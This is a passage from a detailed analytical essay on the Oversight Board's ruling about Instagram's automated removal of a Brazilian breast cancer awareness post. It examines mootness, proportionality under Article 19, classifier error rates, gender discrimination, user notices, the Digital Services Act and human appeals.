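If a clinic in São Paulo had posted the same pink picture to teach its followers the symptoms, that copy would be identical content in a parallel context. If another account had posted the picture to mock the women shown in it, the context would not be parallel. A different guide to the same symptoms would not be identical content, even if the classifier had removed it for the same reason.

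To carry out this duty, Bickert said, Meta's policy team first studies the ruling to determine what counts as identical and which contexts are parallel. The operations team then works out how to apply the decision at scale, including to new posts that use the same content. She warned that some copies are not similar enough for Meta's systems to identify them every time.

Facebook reported in February 2021 that it had started this process for the Brazilian picture, but it did not say how many copies it had found. Bickert had been unable to give a number for any of the first five rulings because Meta was still reviewing them.

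Under the charter, the duty covers identical content that "remains" on Meta's platforms, which leaves a gap that matters in this case. The duty works well when the Board orders a removal, because the copies Meta needs to find are still online. But when the Board overturns a removal, the copies that most need restoring are those the software has already taken down. Douek noted that the Board's decisions were not retrospective and that Facebook had not committed to restoring similar content it had removed.

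The Board therefore overstated the reach of its decisions when it wrote that their impact "extends far beyond the content in this case". The binding part of the ruling could protect copies of the post that were still online or posted later, if Meta's systems recognised them. Other breast cancer guides could benefit only through the recommendations, which Meta was free to reject. But even the limited duty to protect copies answers the argument that the case was moot, because Meta owed that duty only if the Board ruled.

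### Two difficult cases

If the Board selected 20 cases and Meta immediately reversed the eight removals it would be embarrassed to defend, then on Meta's interpretation of the charter, the Board would decide only the other 12. The eight users would get their posts back, but the Board's published rulings would not mention those mistakes, and nobody outside the company could tell whether they had a common cause. In the Brazilian case, *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA* (Monteiro, Martins and colleagues, 2021) similarly argued that although Meta had acknowledged a mistake under its own rules, the removal was not an isolated incident.

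A real example followed in February 2021, when Meta removed an Instagram post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which several governments classify as a terrorist organisation. Meta restored the post on 23 April, three days after announcing that the Board had selected the case. In the update to Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding the Support of Abdullah Ӧcalan* (2021), the company explained only that it had not properly applied an existing policy.

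According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* ruling, Meta discovered while preparing its submission to the Board that in 2018 it had failed to transfer some internal guidance to a new review system. The guidance allowed users to discuss the prison conditions of people Meta had designated as dangerous, and most moderators had worked without it for three years. Meta told the Board that it could not determine how many posts it had removed while the guidance was missing. By 29 June it had still not restored the guidance.

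The Board cited its breast cancer ruling as authority for continuing with the Öcalan case. Meta could have found the missing guidance without a ruling, since the Board's selection of the case was enough to prompt a search. But if the case had ended on 23 April, the public would have had only Facebook's brief explanation. In its update that day, Facebook also acknowledged that the Board was "still able to hear and issue a binding decision" after an enforcement error.

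Meta's interpretation looks better when the mistake is trivial. Suppose a reviewer presses the wrong key and removes a holiday photograph, a hurried colleague confirms the removal on appeal, and Meta restores the photograph once the Board asks about it. A full ruling would occupy a five-member panel and then the whole Board, perhaps for three months, and would establish only that reviewers sometimes make such mistakes. The Board can avoid this waste by choosing other cases, since it does not have to hear every case it has the authority to hear. Meta's rule would also avoid the waste, but it would have prevented the Öcalan ruling.

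In February 2023 the Board announced that it would issue short "summary decisions" on errors that Meta has already reversed, as Fortune's *Meta's Oversight Board promises to make faster Facebook and Instagram moderation decisions* (2023) reported. These bind Meta, but they omit public comments and review by the full Board, and they set no precedent, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* decision. The June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) expressly provide for them. Meta can amend the article containing this provision, but it would need the consent of two-thirds of the Board's members to remove an authority the Board already has.

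## Whether removal by automation alone is proportionate

The Board easily settled whether the removal followed Meta's own rules, since Meta agreed that the health exception covered the Brazilian post. It then considered whether the removal was compatible with freedom of expression under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In this part of the ruling, the Board assessed Meta's use of automation, which Meta had asked it not to consider.

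### A test written for governments

Article 19 lets a state restrict expression only if the restriction passes a three-part test. As the Oversight Board applied it, the parts are:

- Legality: the rule behind the restriction must be clear, precise and publicly accessible.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction must serve a purpose that Article 19 lists, such as protecting the rights of others.
- Necessity and proportionality: the restriction must be suited to its purpose, be the least intrusive means of achieving it, and be proportionate to the interest it protects.

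The Board applies the Article 19 test to a company through the voluntary UN Guiding Principles. *Gender identity and nudity* (2023), the Board's later ruling on two Instagram posts, explains this connection more fully than the breast cancer ruling does. A UN Special Rapporteur, relying on the Guiding Principles, called on social media companies to base their content rules on the test, and the Board adopted that approach. In 2021 Meta announced a human rights policy that reaffirmed its commitment to the Guiding Principles.

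The test therefore applies to Meta because Meta accepted it, and a finding by the Board that Meta failed it has no legal force of its own. After Meta changed its hateful conduct policy in January 2025, the Board complained that the company had shared no public information about any prior human rights review, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*. The Board could not compel Meta to conduct such a review.

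### How the removal fared

The removal failed the legality test because Instagram's Guidelines and Facebook's Community Standards differed on breast cancer, and Meta had not told users which took precedence. It would have been simpler to argue that a restriction must rest on a rule and that this one didn't, because the Community Standard allowed the post. A police officer who confiscates a legal leaflet has no legal authority to do so, however clearly the law is written. The Board's criticism of the two rulebooks was fair, but clearer Guidelines would probably not have changed what the classifier did.

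The nudity rule, at least, met the legitimate aim test. The Board accepted that preventing the sharing of child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images protects the rights of others.

The Board did not assess Meta's other stated reason, that some people may be sensitive to nudity. The Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, an Argentine civil rights group, had argued in a comment in the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2020-004-IG-UA* that protecting people's sensitivity amounts to protecting public morals, and that under UN guidance a restriction on moral grounds cannot derive from a single tradition. Two years later, Meta avoided this objection by telling the Board that the policy was consistent with public morals but not ultimately based on them, because moral standards on nudity vary too widely between cultures. If so, the rule mainly protects people from exploitation,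 and the Board found no sign that the Brazilian pictures were non-consensual.

The Board found the removal disproportionate for two reasons. The first, which concerned only this post, was that removing information of public interest "without cause cannot be proportionate". This would also be true if a human reviewer had removed the post. The second concerned Meta's reliance on software.

The public interest was substantial. A group at the University of São Paulo told the Board that Brazil had an estimated 59,000 new cases of breast cancer in 2019 and that more than 16,000 women had died of it in 2016. The Future of Free Speech's *Case 2020-004-IG-UA*, a comment from the Danish think tank Justitia, added that doctors diagnosed about 40% of Brazilian cases at stage III or IV.

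One American commenter wondered whether a diagram or fewer photographs would have been enough. Another commenter, a critical care nurse, gave a good reason to doubt it. Some of her patients had thought that "orange-peel skin" referred to colour rather than texture, and others thought that an "inverted" nipple was upside down.

### The argument against software acting alone

The Board did not set out its argument about automation in steps, but it seems to be this:

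1. Whether the rules allow a nude image often depends on its context.
2. Software has a limited ability to take context into account.
3. Enforcement by software alone therefore removes too much permitted content.
4. Audits and appeals to a human would correct many of these mistakes without defeating the purpose of the rule.
5. A proportionate restriction is the least intrusive one that achieves its purpose.
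6. Enforcing the adult nudity rule by software alone, without audits or human appeals, is therefore disproportionate.

The fourth step is only partly explicit in the ruling. The Board wrote that audits and appeals would let Meta correct mistakes, but did not discuss their cost or how well they would work.

The third step needs numbers, but the Board had only one post to examine. Monteiro and colleagues, commenting for the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, estimated that Instagram had probably acted wrongly against around 100,000 pieces of content. They based this on how much content Instagram restored after acting against it for nudity. It restored 108,300 pieces in the first quarter of 2020, but only 3,300 in the second and 3,200 in the third, when users could not appeal because of the pandemic. Each of those two quarters had about 105,000 fewer restorations than the first, so their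 method implies about 210,000 wrongful actions over both.

This method assumes that Instagram kept making mistakes at the rate of early 2020. It also can't separate mistakes by software from mistakes by reviewers. According to the comment, Instagram found 93.5% of the removed content proactively, but that figure includes posts that software flagged and a reviewer then removed.

Later evidence has similar problems. In its 2023 ruling, the Board reported that 21% of users' appeals against Instagram nudity removals between April and June 2022 led Meta to restore the content. People are more likely to appeal when they think Meta is wrong, so the error rate for all removals could be much lower. The Board also cited a study by Witt, Suzor and Huggins, who found that up to 22% of the removed images of women's bodies they examined were apparent false positives. The Board disclosed that one of its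 members had co-authored one of the studies it cited.

The Brazilian removal was one of several. *Meta allows more nudity in a medical context* (Saliou, 2022) lists removals of breast cancer prevention campaigns from the company's platforms in 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021. The Oversight Board later took up an animated guide to breast self-examination that Meta removed from Facebook nine years after a user posted it. Fewer than 500 people had viewed it, and Meta acknowledged that the health exception applied. These cases show that the error recurs, but not how often or whether software alone was responsible each time.

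### Reviewers make these mistakes too

The 2023 ruling complicates the fourth step of the argument. It concerned a US couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. They posted two bare-chested pictures, with nipples covered, while raising money for surgery. Meta removed both under its rule on sexual solicitation and later admitted both removals were wrong.

Software initially rated one of the posts as unlikely to break the rules. Three users reported it and reviewers cleared it, but after a fourth report another reviewer removed it. Software flagged the other post three times. Reviewers cleared it the first two times, and a reviewer removed it the third time. The couple appealed, but Meta did not restore either post after human reviewers looked at both again.

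Repeated review can cause wrongful removals. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly removing a permitted post, and their decisions are independent, the chance that the post is removed within four reviews is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Meta's view that wrongful flags matter less than wrongful removals is true of a single flag, but it is weaker when a classifier keeps flagging the same permitted post, because each review is another chance to remove it by mistake.

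A human appeal is worth having only if the reviewer is likely to notice what the software missed. A reviewer probably would have noticed with the Brazilian post, since anyone who could read the Portuguese title would have seen that it was about breast cancer. The couple's case was harder because Meta's internal guidance was broader than its public rule, so a reviewer who followed the guidance carefully could still reach the wrong answer.

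### Where the Board accepted automation

The Board called automated technologies essential for detecting content that may break the rules. It also accepted that software may need to remove child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images quickly, because they cause immediate and irreparable harm. It wanted Meta to remove these images under the rules written specifically for them and to tell users which rules it had applied. Even in these cases, it thought Meta should audit the removals and let users appeal to a human.

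Waiting for a reviewer does more harm when an intimate image has been shared without consent. If the image stays up for a day, other people can copy it and the victim may never get it back. Mistakenly leaving up a breast cancer guide for a day, or even a pornographic picture of a consenting adult, does much less harm. Software isn't necessarily better at judging context when consent is the issue, because a photograph may contain no more evidence of whether its subject consented than of whether its purpose is educational.

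Some automated removal also needs no new judgment about context. Meta pointed out that software may find and remove identical copies of content a reviewer has already rejected, and complained that the Board used "automation" too broadly. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help Meta in the Brazilian case, where a classifier made the decision.

The Board's conclusion would therefore allow Meta's software to remove a breast cancer guide before any person saw it, as long as the user could appeal to a human and Meta audited such removals. The Board later recorded that Meta had declined to offer the human appeal after assessing its feasibility.

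### Outcome and method

Meta's request that the Board judge only the outcome of enforcement has some merit. The user lost the post for the same number of weeks whether a classifier or a person removed it, and the Board could find that the post should be up without knowing which had removed it.

The proportionality test requires the least intrusive means, which is hard to assess without looking at how the post was removed. The method of removal also affects how often the mistake will happen again. A reviewer who removes one breast cancer guide in a hurry may leave the next one up, whereas an unchanged classifier that scores a guide highly will give the same picture the same score every time and will probably score similar guides highly too. The Board's recommendations concerned those other guides as well as the removed post.

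Meta also argued about method, not just outcomes. In its February 2021 reply, it defended automated removal by comparing the accuracy of automation with that of human reviewers. If only outcomes matter, Meta should have been willing to publish how often its automated removals were wrong, but it told the Board it needed more time to work out how to report this.

### What "at least as accurate" leaves out

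Meta said it usually launches automated removal only when it is "at least as accurate as content reviewers". It cited this condition to explain both why it might use automation to re-review appealed decisions and why it was reluctant to tell users that software had acted against them. It added that it didn't want to exaggerate how often reviewers get things right.

If the claim is true, it undermines any assumption that people moderate better than software. But Meta did not say how it measured accuracy, how accurate its reviewers were, or whether it repeated the comparison after launch. The claim is also compatible with Meta's admission that its system may do worse on breast cancer posts, since a system can be better than reviewers on average but much worse on one kind of post.

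Removing everything was 99.8% accurate in the earlier invented population of a million posts. That was an extreme case, but a more realistic system has the same problem. Suppose again that 998,000 posts break the rules and 2,000 are permitted awareness posts. Software decides correctly on 99.5% of the rule-breaking posts but only 10% of the awareness posts. Reviewers decide correctly on 99% and 95%, respectively.

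| | Software | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 4,990 | 9,980 |
| Awareness posts wrongly removed | 1,800 | 100 |
| Correct decisions overall | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The software passes Meta's test, although it wrongly removes 18 times as many awareness posts. It also removes 4,990 more posts that break the rules. Overall accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, so it can't show whether that benefit justifies wrongly removing 1,700 more awareness posts.

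Meta isn't limited to the options in these columns. In the earlier example, having people review only the posts that mention breast cancer took about 200 hours. Unless evasion made the real workload far higher, Meta had a less intrusive means available, and the Board's argument succeeds for this kind of post, whatever the average accuracy.

Legal scholars disagree about how far to judge moderation by its error rates. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), Douek argued that enforcement at the scale of large platforms is always a matter of probability, so the useful questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. On that view, one wrongful removal proves little. This does not excuse Meta, though, because outsiders cannot answer those questions without the company's figures. Someone who prefers to leave up a little more nudity can also reasonably want a higher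 threshold for removal.

Llansó (2020) argued in *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem* that automated filtering conflicts with the strong presumption in human rights law against censoring speech in advance, and that better accuracy would not fix this. Her objection is strongest when software blocks a post before anyone can see it. The Board's ruling does not record how long the Brazilian post was up before the classifier removed it. The Board's position is closer to Douek's, because the Board would allow automated removal if Meta measured and corrected the errors.

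The Board later rejected overall averages as a sufficient measure. In its 2023 ruling, it cited an earlier decision, on a post by an Indigenous artist, that Meta had to evaluate the effects of enforcement on specific groups as well as across all users. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, last updated in February 2025, describes the company's response for breast cancer awareness posts specifically, so Meta can evidently evaluate them separately.

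### Women's speech and women's health

The Board also thought the removal raised discrimination concerns. Meta's rule forbids uncovered female nipples but not male ones, so a guide to breast cancer in men could show bare chests without needing the health exception. A classifier that failed to apply the exception would therefore remove a similar guide for women but have no reason to remove the one for men. The Board concluded that enforcing such a rule with inaccurate software would probably burden women more, and that in Brazil this endangered their right to health as well as their freedom of expression.

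Removing a breast cancer post burdens the speech of whoever shared it, which could be a man or a hospital, but the burden on health falls mostly on women because they are most of the people who miss the information. The Asociación por los Derechos Civiles made this point more directly than the Board did, arguing that restricting information about breast cancer affects women more because they get the disease far more often than men.

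The Board had no figures on wrongful removals by sex. Its analysis called a disproportionate effect on women "likely", while the summary of the decision stated it as a fact. The more cautious version is easier to defend. Leu and colleagues found that one classifier was biased against pictures of women, which makes a similar bias in Meta's software plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

This argument depends on the software being inaccurate. If a classifier were perfect, it would remove only the pictures of women that the rule forbids, and the Board's objection would no longer apply. Several commenters, however, thought the rule itself was the problem.

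Monteiro and colleagues argued that Meta was taking a side in a long-running Brazilian debate about how society should see the female body, and was imposing a sexualised view on women who did not share it. They were also concerned that Meta might treat transgender men as women even when Brazilian law recognised them as men. Brazil's Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that people could change their registered name and gender without surgery, and the wait for surgery could be up to 18 years.

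They proposed that Meta target sexual activity instead of body parts or, if that was unworkable, ban nipples regardless of gender. The ban would treat men and women alike, but breast cancer guides would still depend on an exception that software could miss. A rule about sexual activity would need no exception for the guides, but software would have to identify what is sexual, and the Microsoft tool that The Guardian's journalists tested rated a clinical breast examination as explicitly sexual.

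In its comment for The Future of Free Speech, Justitia said that banning images of female but not male nipples raised concerns under Article 19 and Article 26 of the covenant, which prohibits discrimination. It cited a US appeals court's 2019 decision rejecting a ban on women going topless in public. It also recommended that the Board use the US Supreme Court's test for obscenity. That test would easily protect a cancer guide, but it would also protect a great deal of lawful pornography, so it is a poor substitute for Meta's rule.

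The Asociación por los Derechos Civiles objected to treating women's bodies differently on moral grounds, but its proposals were more modest. It wanted an explicit exception for breast cancer campaigns, which the Community Standard already had but Instagram's Guidelines lacked, and suggested warning labels as a less harmful way to protect sensitive users.

The Board noted that several comments called the policy discriminatory, but did not decide whether it was. It did not need to, since the existing rule, correctly applied, allowed the post. The Board did criticise automation, although it did not need to do that to restore the post either. A possible justification for treating the two issues differently is that the case provided evidence of how the software failed, but the post did not test any of the rule's prohibitions.

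### The 2023 decision and the current rule

The Oversight Board reviewed Meta's nudity policy itself in January 2023. It found that the policy placed greater barriers on women, transgender and non-binary people, and named InternetLab among the commenters who had objected to the sexualisation of their bodies. It asked Meta to conduct a full human rights impact assessment and then adopt clear criteria that do not discriminate by sex or gender.

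Board members disagreed about whether the nudity rule should be the same for everyone. Some thought it should. Others agreed in principle but doubted Meta could control non-consensual intimate images without taking sex and gender into account. Still others thought human rights law permits such distinctions when they are reasonable and objective, and that an identical rule could cause other harms.

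Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo* calls the company's response "implementing in part". Meta committed only to focused internal due diligence. It argued that allowing all forms of nudity would risk severe harm to privacy and dignity, especially for women and gender non-conforming people. It also said it had updated the policy more than 13 times in five years to distinguish medical, artistic and political nudity, and that these updates had produced the detail the Board found confusing.

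Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy still distinguishes between male and female nipples. It forbids visible female nipples except in breastfeeding or protest, but allows them in a medical or health context with a label warning that the content may be sensitive. The clause on nipples no longer names breast cancer awareness, though a guide to breast cancer symptoms plainly has a health context. The Brazilian post should therefore stay up under the current rule, behind the kind of label the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles had suggested. A label is less intrusive than removal, but Meta's software still has to detect the health context first, because a picture without it remains forbidden.

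## Telling users which rule was applied and whether a machine applied it

The health exception allowed the Brazilian post, but Meta's notice to the user did not mention it. Meta also did not tell the user that software had made the decision. The Board asked Meta to tell users both things in future.

When Meta tells users which rule it believes a post broke, they can compare the post with the rule, look for an exception, and decide whether to appeal, edit the post or accept the removal. Meta can also tell them whether software or a person made the decision. An automated decision may be right, but a user who knows that only software has processed a post has a good reason to ask for a person to review it.

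If the notice had quoted the health exception and disclosed the automation, the Brazilian user would have known that the rules allowed the picture and that no person had yet reviewed it. Without the disclosure, the user might have assumed that a reviewer had considered the exception and rejected it. A notice that mentioned only the automation would have left the user unaware that the rules allowed the picture.

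### What the user could have learned from the Guidelines

The Guidelines, the only rules Meta cited to the user, did not present mastectomy scars and breastfeeding as examples of a wider exception. A careful reader would probably have concluded that Meta was right to remove the post. The user would have had to follow a link to the Community Standard to find the clause on breast cancer awareness, and then guess which text took precedence.

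In February 2021 Meta admitted that it had not told the Instagram user that it allows female nipples in health contexts, although the same notice on Facebook would have included this. Meta therefore already had suitable wording but did not use it on Instagram.

By then, Meta had also revised the Guidelines. The new text allows photographs "in the context of breastfeeding, birth-giving and after-birth moments", in "health-related situations (for example, post-mastectomy, breast cancer awareness or gender confirmation surgery)" and in "an act of protest". The words "for example" may help users as much as the mention of breast cancer does, because the text now also covers health-related photographs Meta did not list, such as one of an infected nipple piercing posted to warn others.

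### Which rulebook prevails

Meta took much longer to explain how the two rulebooks relate. In February 2021 it promised to explain this in its forthcoming Transparency Center and to write more comprehensive Guidelines. It pointed out that the two apps' rules differ in a few places. For example, people may have several Instagram accounts for different purposes, but only one Facebook account, under their authentic identity. If the Community Standards prevailed in every conflict, as the Board proposed, Instagram users would have to give up their extra accounts. A workable explanation therefore also had to list the differences.

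By July 2021 Facebook had changed the nudity text but was still working on the fuller Guidelines and wanted better systems for handling policy updates across both apps. In November Meta was still planning the changes. In January 2022, responding to a later Board case, it committed to matching the Guidelines to the Community Standards wherever the two apps shared a policy, and to making the remaining differences clear. In its March update, Meta (2022) expected to finish this within months.

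By August, Meta (2022) had changed the plan and intended to combine the two rulebooks, partly for clarity and partly because it had adopted a new corporate brand. It had begun mapping one text onto the other and had hoped to publish the combined rules by the end of 2022, but warned that urgent regulatory work might delay them until 2023.

By 2025 Meta's Community Standards covered Instagram as well as Facebook, Messenger and Threads. A single set of rules removes most of the need to explain which platform's rules take precedence. An Instagram user whose awareness post is removed can find the health exception in the same place as a Facebook user, if the removal notice directs them there.

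### Naming the specific rule

The Board wanted notices to identify the specific rule within a Community Standard. Meta replied that its Instagram notices already named the general policy, such as hate speech or adult nudity, but agreed that it would like to give more detail.

Facebook explained the difficulty of telling users which rule was applied in its response to another case, about Armenians in Azerbaijan. It wrote that reviewers often record the type of violation but not always the specific line of the policy. Automated enforcement often works at the level of a whole policy area, because Facebook considered it technologically infeasible to build a separate AI system for every line.

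If a classifier produces only a score for how likely a post is to violate the nudity policy, Meta cannot use that score to tell the user which line of the policy the post supposedly broke. Software that inferred the line would sometimes be wrong, and the user would then argue against a rule that Meta had not applied.

However, the Brazilian user did not need a more detailed prediction, because Meta could include the health exception in every nudity notice, whatever the classifier had detected, and let the user work out whether it applied. According to Meta, Facebook users already received roughly this kind of notice.

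Meta reported most of its progress under other policies. By July 2021 Facebook was using an additional classifier to predict which of nine kinds of hate speech a post contained, including dehumanisation, exclusion and slurs. People who used Facebook in English then received a more specific notice. One additional model could distinguish all nine categories, which weakens the argument that detailed notices would need a separate system for every rule.

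By November 2021 Meta was testing these hate speech notices in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, and on Instagram too. It then began testing notices about bullying and harassment in seven languages.

By August 2022 Meta had launched notices worldwide, in English, that named the policy behind an enforcement action. They covered several policies, and Meta planned to include most of the others by the end of the year. It would assess whether notices could identify the part of the policy that a user had broken only after that. Meta presented the new notices as an improvement on telling users only that it had acted against their content, although it had claimed in February 2021 that its notices already named the policy. Meta did not explain in the August update how the new notices differed from the earlier ones.

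### Notices that name the wrong rule

A more specific notice can mislead a user if it names the wrong rule. Suppose Meta removes a breast cancer guide for sexual solicitation but tells the user that the guide broke the nudity rule. The user can show that the health exception applies and still lose the appeal, because Meta was enforcing a different rule.

In another case, the Board asked Meta to name in its notices the standard it had actually enforced, and to allow another appeal if that standard changed. Meta declined in early 2022. Its preliminary analysis had found that the type of violation changed in only a small percentage of appeals, usually between similar policies. Meta said accommodating these cases would require fundamental changes to its review systems.

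In a later case about Sudan, the Board recommended that Meta develop tools to correct notices that cited the wrong standard. Meta declined this too in its report on the second half of 2025, because it found such cases infrequent and had other priorities.

Meta gave no percentage in either response. Rarity is a reasonable argument against an expensive change, but at Meta's scale a small percentage can still be a lot of people. In a hypothetical million appeals, if the rule changed in 0.5% of them, 5,000 users would have received the wrong explanation. Meta also could have sent a corrected message by hand in the cases it knew about, without redesigning its review system.

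### Why users should know about automation

The Board linked telling users about automation to their right to a remedy. It was concerned that Meta did not tell users when software had acted against their content, and that users might not be able to appeal to a person. These problems reinforce each other, because a user who assumes that a reviewer removed the post has little reason to complain about the lack of human review.

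The Board also asked for an accessible description of what automation means. A user who read "Our technology removed this post" would know that software was involved, but not whether a reviewer had checked the result. The useful information for the Brazilian user was that the software had acted alone.

Meta agreed that automated systems have a limited understanding of context, but it worried that telling users whether a decision was automated might confuse them. Its earlier research had found that users had different perceptions and expectations of human and automated review. A notice also had to make sense to billions of people with different levels of comprehension. Meta also did not want to give users too much confidence in reviewers.

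In the Brazilian case, a user prejudiced against software who learned that a machine had removed a cancer guide would probably have suspected, correctly, that the removal didn't take the post's purpose into account.

Meta's worry is more persuasive in the case of the US couple whose fundraising pictures reviewers wrongly removed. If Meta had told the couple that a person made the decision, they might have assumed that someone had carefully considered the context.

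Withholding the information doesn't prevent this mistake, though, because users who get no explanation have to guess whether a person or software made the decision, and their guesses will depend on the same preconceptions. Meta could instead tell them that both reviewers and software make mistakes.

### Decisions that involve both software and people

Meta also objected that many decisions combine human and automated work, as when software removes copies of content a reviewer rejected. It said it needed research on how best to explain these decisions.

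Most of them can be described in a sentence or two. The notices in this table are invented.

| What happened | A possible notice |
|---|---|
| A classifier removed a post before anyone reviewed it | Software detected and removed your post. No person has looked at it. |
| Software flagged a post and a reviewer removed it | Software flagged your post. A reviewer then decided to remove it. |
| A reviewer rejected a picture and software removed a copy | Software removed your post because it matches a picture that a reviewer rejected. |
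| A classifier removed a post and a reviewer upheld the removal on appeal | After your appeal, a reviewer looked at your post and agreed with the removal. |

The notice about copies would be particularly useful. Suppose a reviewer rejected the pink picture from the Brazilian post because another account had used it to mock the women shown. A clinic then posted the same picture to teach people the symptoms, and software removed it as a copy. Nobody had reviewed the clinic's use of the picture, and the clinic could explain how its use differed only if it knew its post had been removed as a copy.

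Meta used the example of a reviewer who upholds an automated removal to show why sorting decisions into "automated" and "manual" is not straightforward. Such a case is hard to count in published statistics, which may need to put all of it in one category. Meta can avoid this problem in notices by sending one after the removal and another after the appeal.

The case is harder when a reviewer approves the software's recommendation within seconds. A notice saying that a reviewer made the decision would be true, but the user might imagine a much more independent judgment. Meta's objection has some force here, since an accurate notice would have to describe how much the reviewer relied on the software.

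### The experiment on Facebook

In February 2021, Meta promised to test the effect of telling people how it had made a decision. It reported in its July update that it had launched the test on Facebook. Participants saw whether technology or a content reviewer had made the enforcement decision about their content. Meta planned to measure whether they understood more clearly who had removed it, and whether repeat violations and appeals increased. It expected to finish the analysis by the end of September.

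In November Meta reported no substantive progress. Because of delays, it now expected to finish the test and analyse the results by the end of the year.

In March 2022 Meta wrote that it had run the experiment with a small group of people from September through November 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the July announcement. The test announced in July may have been an earlier version, or Facebook may have announced it before the main experiment began.

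Meta said it had analysed how the notices affected people's experiences, such as whether they thought the process was fair, and their behaviour, such as whether appeals or later violations decreased. It then decided to introduce the notices, starting in certain locations. Its account of the experiment left out the number of participants and the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the notices improved understanding, changed behaviour or did no harm. Meta promised to brief the Board on the findings.

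The number of appeals is also difficult to interpret. More appeals are a benefit if they correct more mistakes, though Meta's updates seem to treat a rise as a possible drawback. Suppose two groups of the same size lose posts. In the group without the automation notice, 1,000 people appeal and Meta restores 200 posts. In the group with the notice, 1,500 appeal. If Meta restores 350 of their posts, the additional 500 appeals have led to 150 more restorations. If it restores only 210, nearly all of the additional appeals failed. A useful report would therefore include the number of successful appeals as well as the total.

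### The pilot in France

In the second quarter of 2022, Meta began piloting the notices in France on Facebook and Instagram. The notices told people whether human or automated review had led to an enforcement action and gave more detail about the violation.

The August update is inconsistent about who received the new notices. Its summary mentions removed content, groups and pages as well as disabled accounts, but the detailed entry mentions only disabled accounts. If the detailed entry is complete, a French user who had a single breast cancer post removed would not have received one.

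The notices also listed possible legal consequences under local law, which suggests that Meta designed them partly with regulation in mind. The launch prompted Meta's leadership and integrity teams to discuss how to define automated review. So mixed decisions did pose a difficulty, but Meta still started telling users about automation.

Meta planned to extend the notices to more countries that year and use the data to improve them before a worldwide launch. It still said it was implementing the Board's recommendation in part.

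### Article 17 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has since required both kinds of notice by law. The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation on online services, has applied to Facebook and Instagram since August 2023. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a user's content because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must generally send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must explain what it restricted, the facts behind the decision and how to challenge it. When it relies on its own terms, it must also identify the term and explain why the content breaks it.

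Where applicable, the platform must also explain how it used automation in making the decision and whether automation detected the content. The law thus separates detection from enforcement, as the Board's case required. A platform must disclose its use of automation even if people also took part.

If a user in Lisbon posted the pink picture today and a classifier removed it, Meta would have to disclose that it had used software both to find the post and to decide to remove it. Meta would also have to explain why the picture broke the nudity rule, which would be hard to do properly without considering the health exception.

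Article 17 does not expressly require platforms to list the exceptions to a rule or to say explicitly that no person has looked at a post. It requires statements to be easy to understand and as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances. A platform could try to meet that standard with a general paragraph about nudity and another about automation, but these would help the user much less than the sentence about health contexts that Facebook already had in 2021.

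The regulation would not have helped the user in this case, who was in Brazil, because it protects people in the EU. Users elsewhere depend on their own country's laws or on what Meta chooses to tell them.

Meta's recent reports provide little evidence about those users. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, March 2026) describes progress on the 326 recommendations Meta had responded to by December 2025. The transparency chapter of its appendix has no entry for the automation notice, although Meta had included it in that category in earlier updates. Meta had probably closed the item by then, but it could have done so after launching the notice worldwide or after deciding to go no further.

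In the same appendix, Meta says it is working to keep its enforcement notices clear, accurate and compliant with regulation, and refers to its reports under the Digital Services Act. This general assurance doesn't show that Meta now tells users in Brazil whether software removed their posts.

In June 2026, the Board was still asking Meta for better explanations, now for users who lose their whole account. It upheld Meta's permanent ban on an Instagram account that had threatened a journalist, but recommended that Meta set consistent rules for such bans and give affected users clear information and ways to appeal, according to Arab News' *Meta 'supreme court' calls for clear rules on account bans*.

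## Appeal to a human reviewer

A clear notice helps users only if they can appeal to someone who might change the decision. The Board recommended that Meta let users appeal automated nudity removals to a human reviewer. Meta reported in July 2021 that it had fully implemented the recommendation, but the Board later recorded that Meta had declined it.

### Where a person can step in

"Human review" can mean that a reviewer checks a post before Meta removes it, or that a reviewer reads the user's appeal afterwards. Meta can offer an appeal button without providing either kind of review.

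Human review before removal would have protected the Brazilian post best. The picture would have stayed online until a reviewer opened it, and the reviewer would probably have left it up. But reviewers would have to open every post the software flags, including the pornography it flags correctly.

An appeal button only records that the user disagrees. Meta can then send the post to a reviewer, run software on it again or close the appeal. In the last two cases, the user has used up the appeal without a person considering it.

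A reviewer who reads the appeal can correct a mistaken removal, although the post stays down in the meantime. Reviewing only the appealed posts takes much less time than checking every post before removal. If software removes 100,000 posts and users appeal 5% of the removals, reviewers have 5,000 posts to check. At a minute each, that takes about 83 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 100,000.

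The Oversight Board wrote that Meta should "ensure users can appeal decisions taken by automated systems to human review" when the company finds that their content broke the adult nudity standard. The recommendation did not cover posts that a human reviewer had removed. The Board also did not ask Meta to have a person check nude images before removing them, though its complaint about a lack of "proper human oversight" could suggest that it did.

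### Appeals in exploitation cases

The Board wanted users to be able to appeal even when Meta removes images to prevent child sexual exploitation or the sharing of intimate images without consent. Without appeals, Meta could not reverse mistaken removals of consensual adult nudity that its rules permit.

An appeal matters more in these cases because, as the Board noted, the exceptions for consensual adult nudity do not apply under the exploitation rules. If software mistakes a woman's photograph of her own mastectomy scars for an intimate image shared without her consent, she can't rely on the health exception. She has to tell someone that she is the woman in the picture and posted it herself, because the image alone won't establish that.

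Allowing the appeal puts victims at little risk as long as Meta keeps the image down until a reviewer decides. But people who did share an image without consent can appeal too, and a reviewer may believe them. Each appeal also requires another person to look at what may be a picture of abuse. The Board did not weigh these drawbacks, apart from its general request that Meta protect moderators' health during the pandemic.

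### The right to a remedy

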